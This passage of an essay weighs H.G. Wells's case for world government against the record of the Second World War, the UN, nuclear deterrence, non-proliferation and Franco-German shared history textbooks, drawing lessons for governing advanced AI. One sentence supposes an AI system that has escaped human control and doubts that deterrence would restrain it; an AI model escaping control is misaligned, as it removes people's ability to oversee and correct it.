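The Second World War is a rough test of Wells's original argument. It began 19 years after he published the *Outline* and killed several times as many people as the First. Germany had some of the best schools and universities in the world, which fits his view that learning alone would not keep the peace. But the war is weak evidence for or against his remedy, because no country had tried it.

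No world state followed. The United Nations, founded in 1945, has no army of its own, and any of five countries can veto action by its Security Council. Wells thought separate sovereign states would go on fighting for as long as they existed, and many have. But he has so far been too pessimistic about the most important danger of a world without a common government. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

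Luck is part of the reason there has been no nuclear war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a computer warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm, but another officer might not have. The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of one had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. At 3% a year, it would have had about a 10% chance. The record therefore doesn't rule out a 1% annual risk, which would add up to a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century.

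Deterrence probably did more than luck to prevent nuclear war in ordinary years. Leaders on both sides knew that an attack would bring their own destruction, and they didn't need a shared history of mankind to understand that. But deterrence requires an enemy who can be identified and wants to survive. It might keep one government from using AI to attack another. It would do little against a suicidal cult, and nobody knows whether it would work on an AI system that had escaped human control.

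Institutions helped by reducing how often the world had to rely on luck. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that this system also took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it could work because enriched uranium is hard to make. They see no equally effective bottleneck for AI. Rendall and colleagues add that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear risk, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

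Western Europe came closest to trying Wells's own remedy. French and German historians agreed in 1951 on how to treat disputed questions in their countries' past, and in 2006 publishers brought out a history textbook for schools in both. The two countries have stayed at peace, but they also had American troops nearby, a common enemy and increasingly connected economies, so it is hard to say how much the teaching contributed. The two countries began this work only after fighting three wars in 70 years. Hotlines between nuclear powers are a more encouraging precedent for a danger that might allow no second attempt, because Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened them but did not kill millions.
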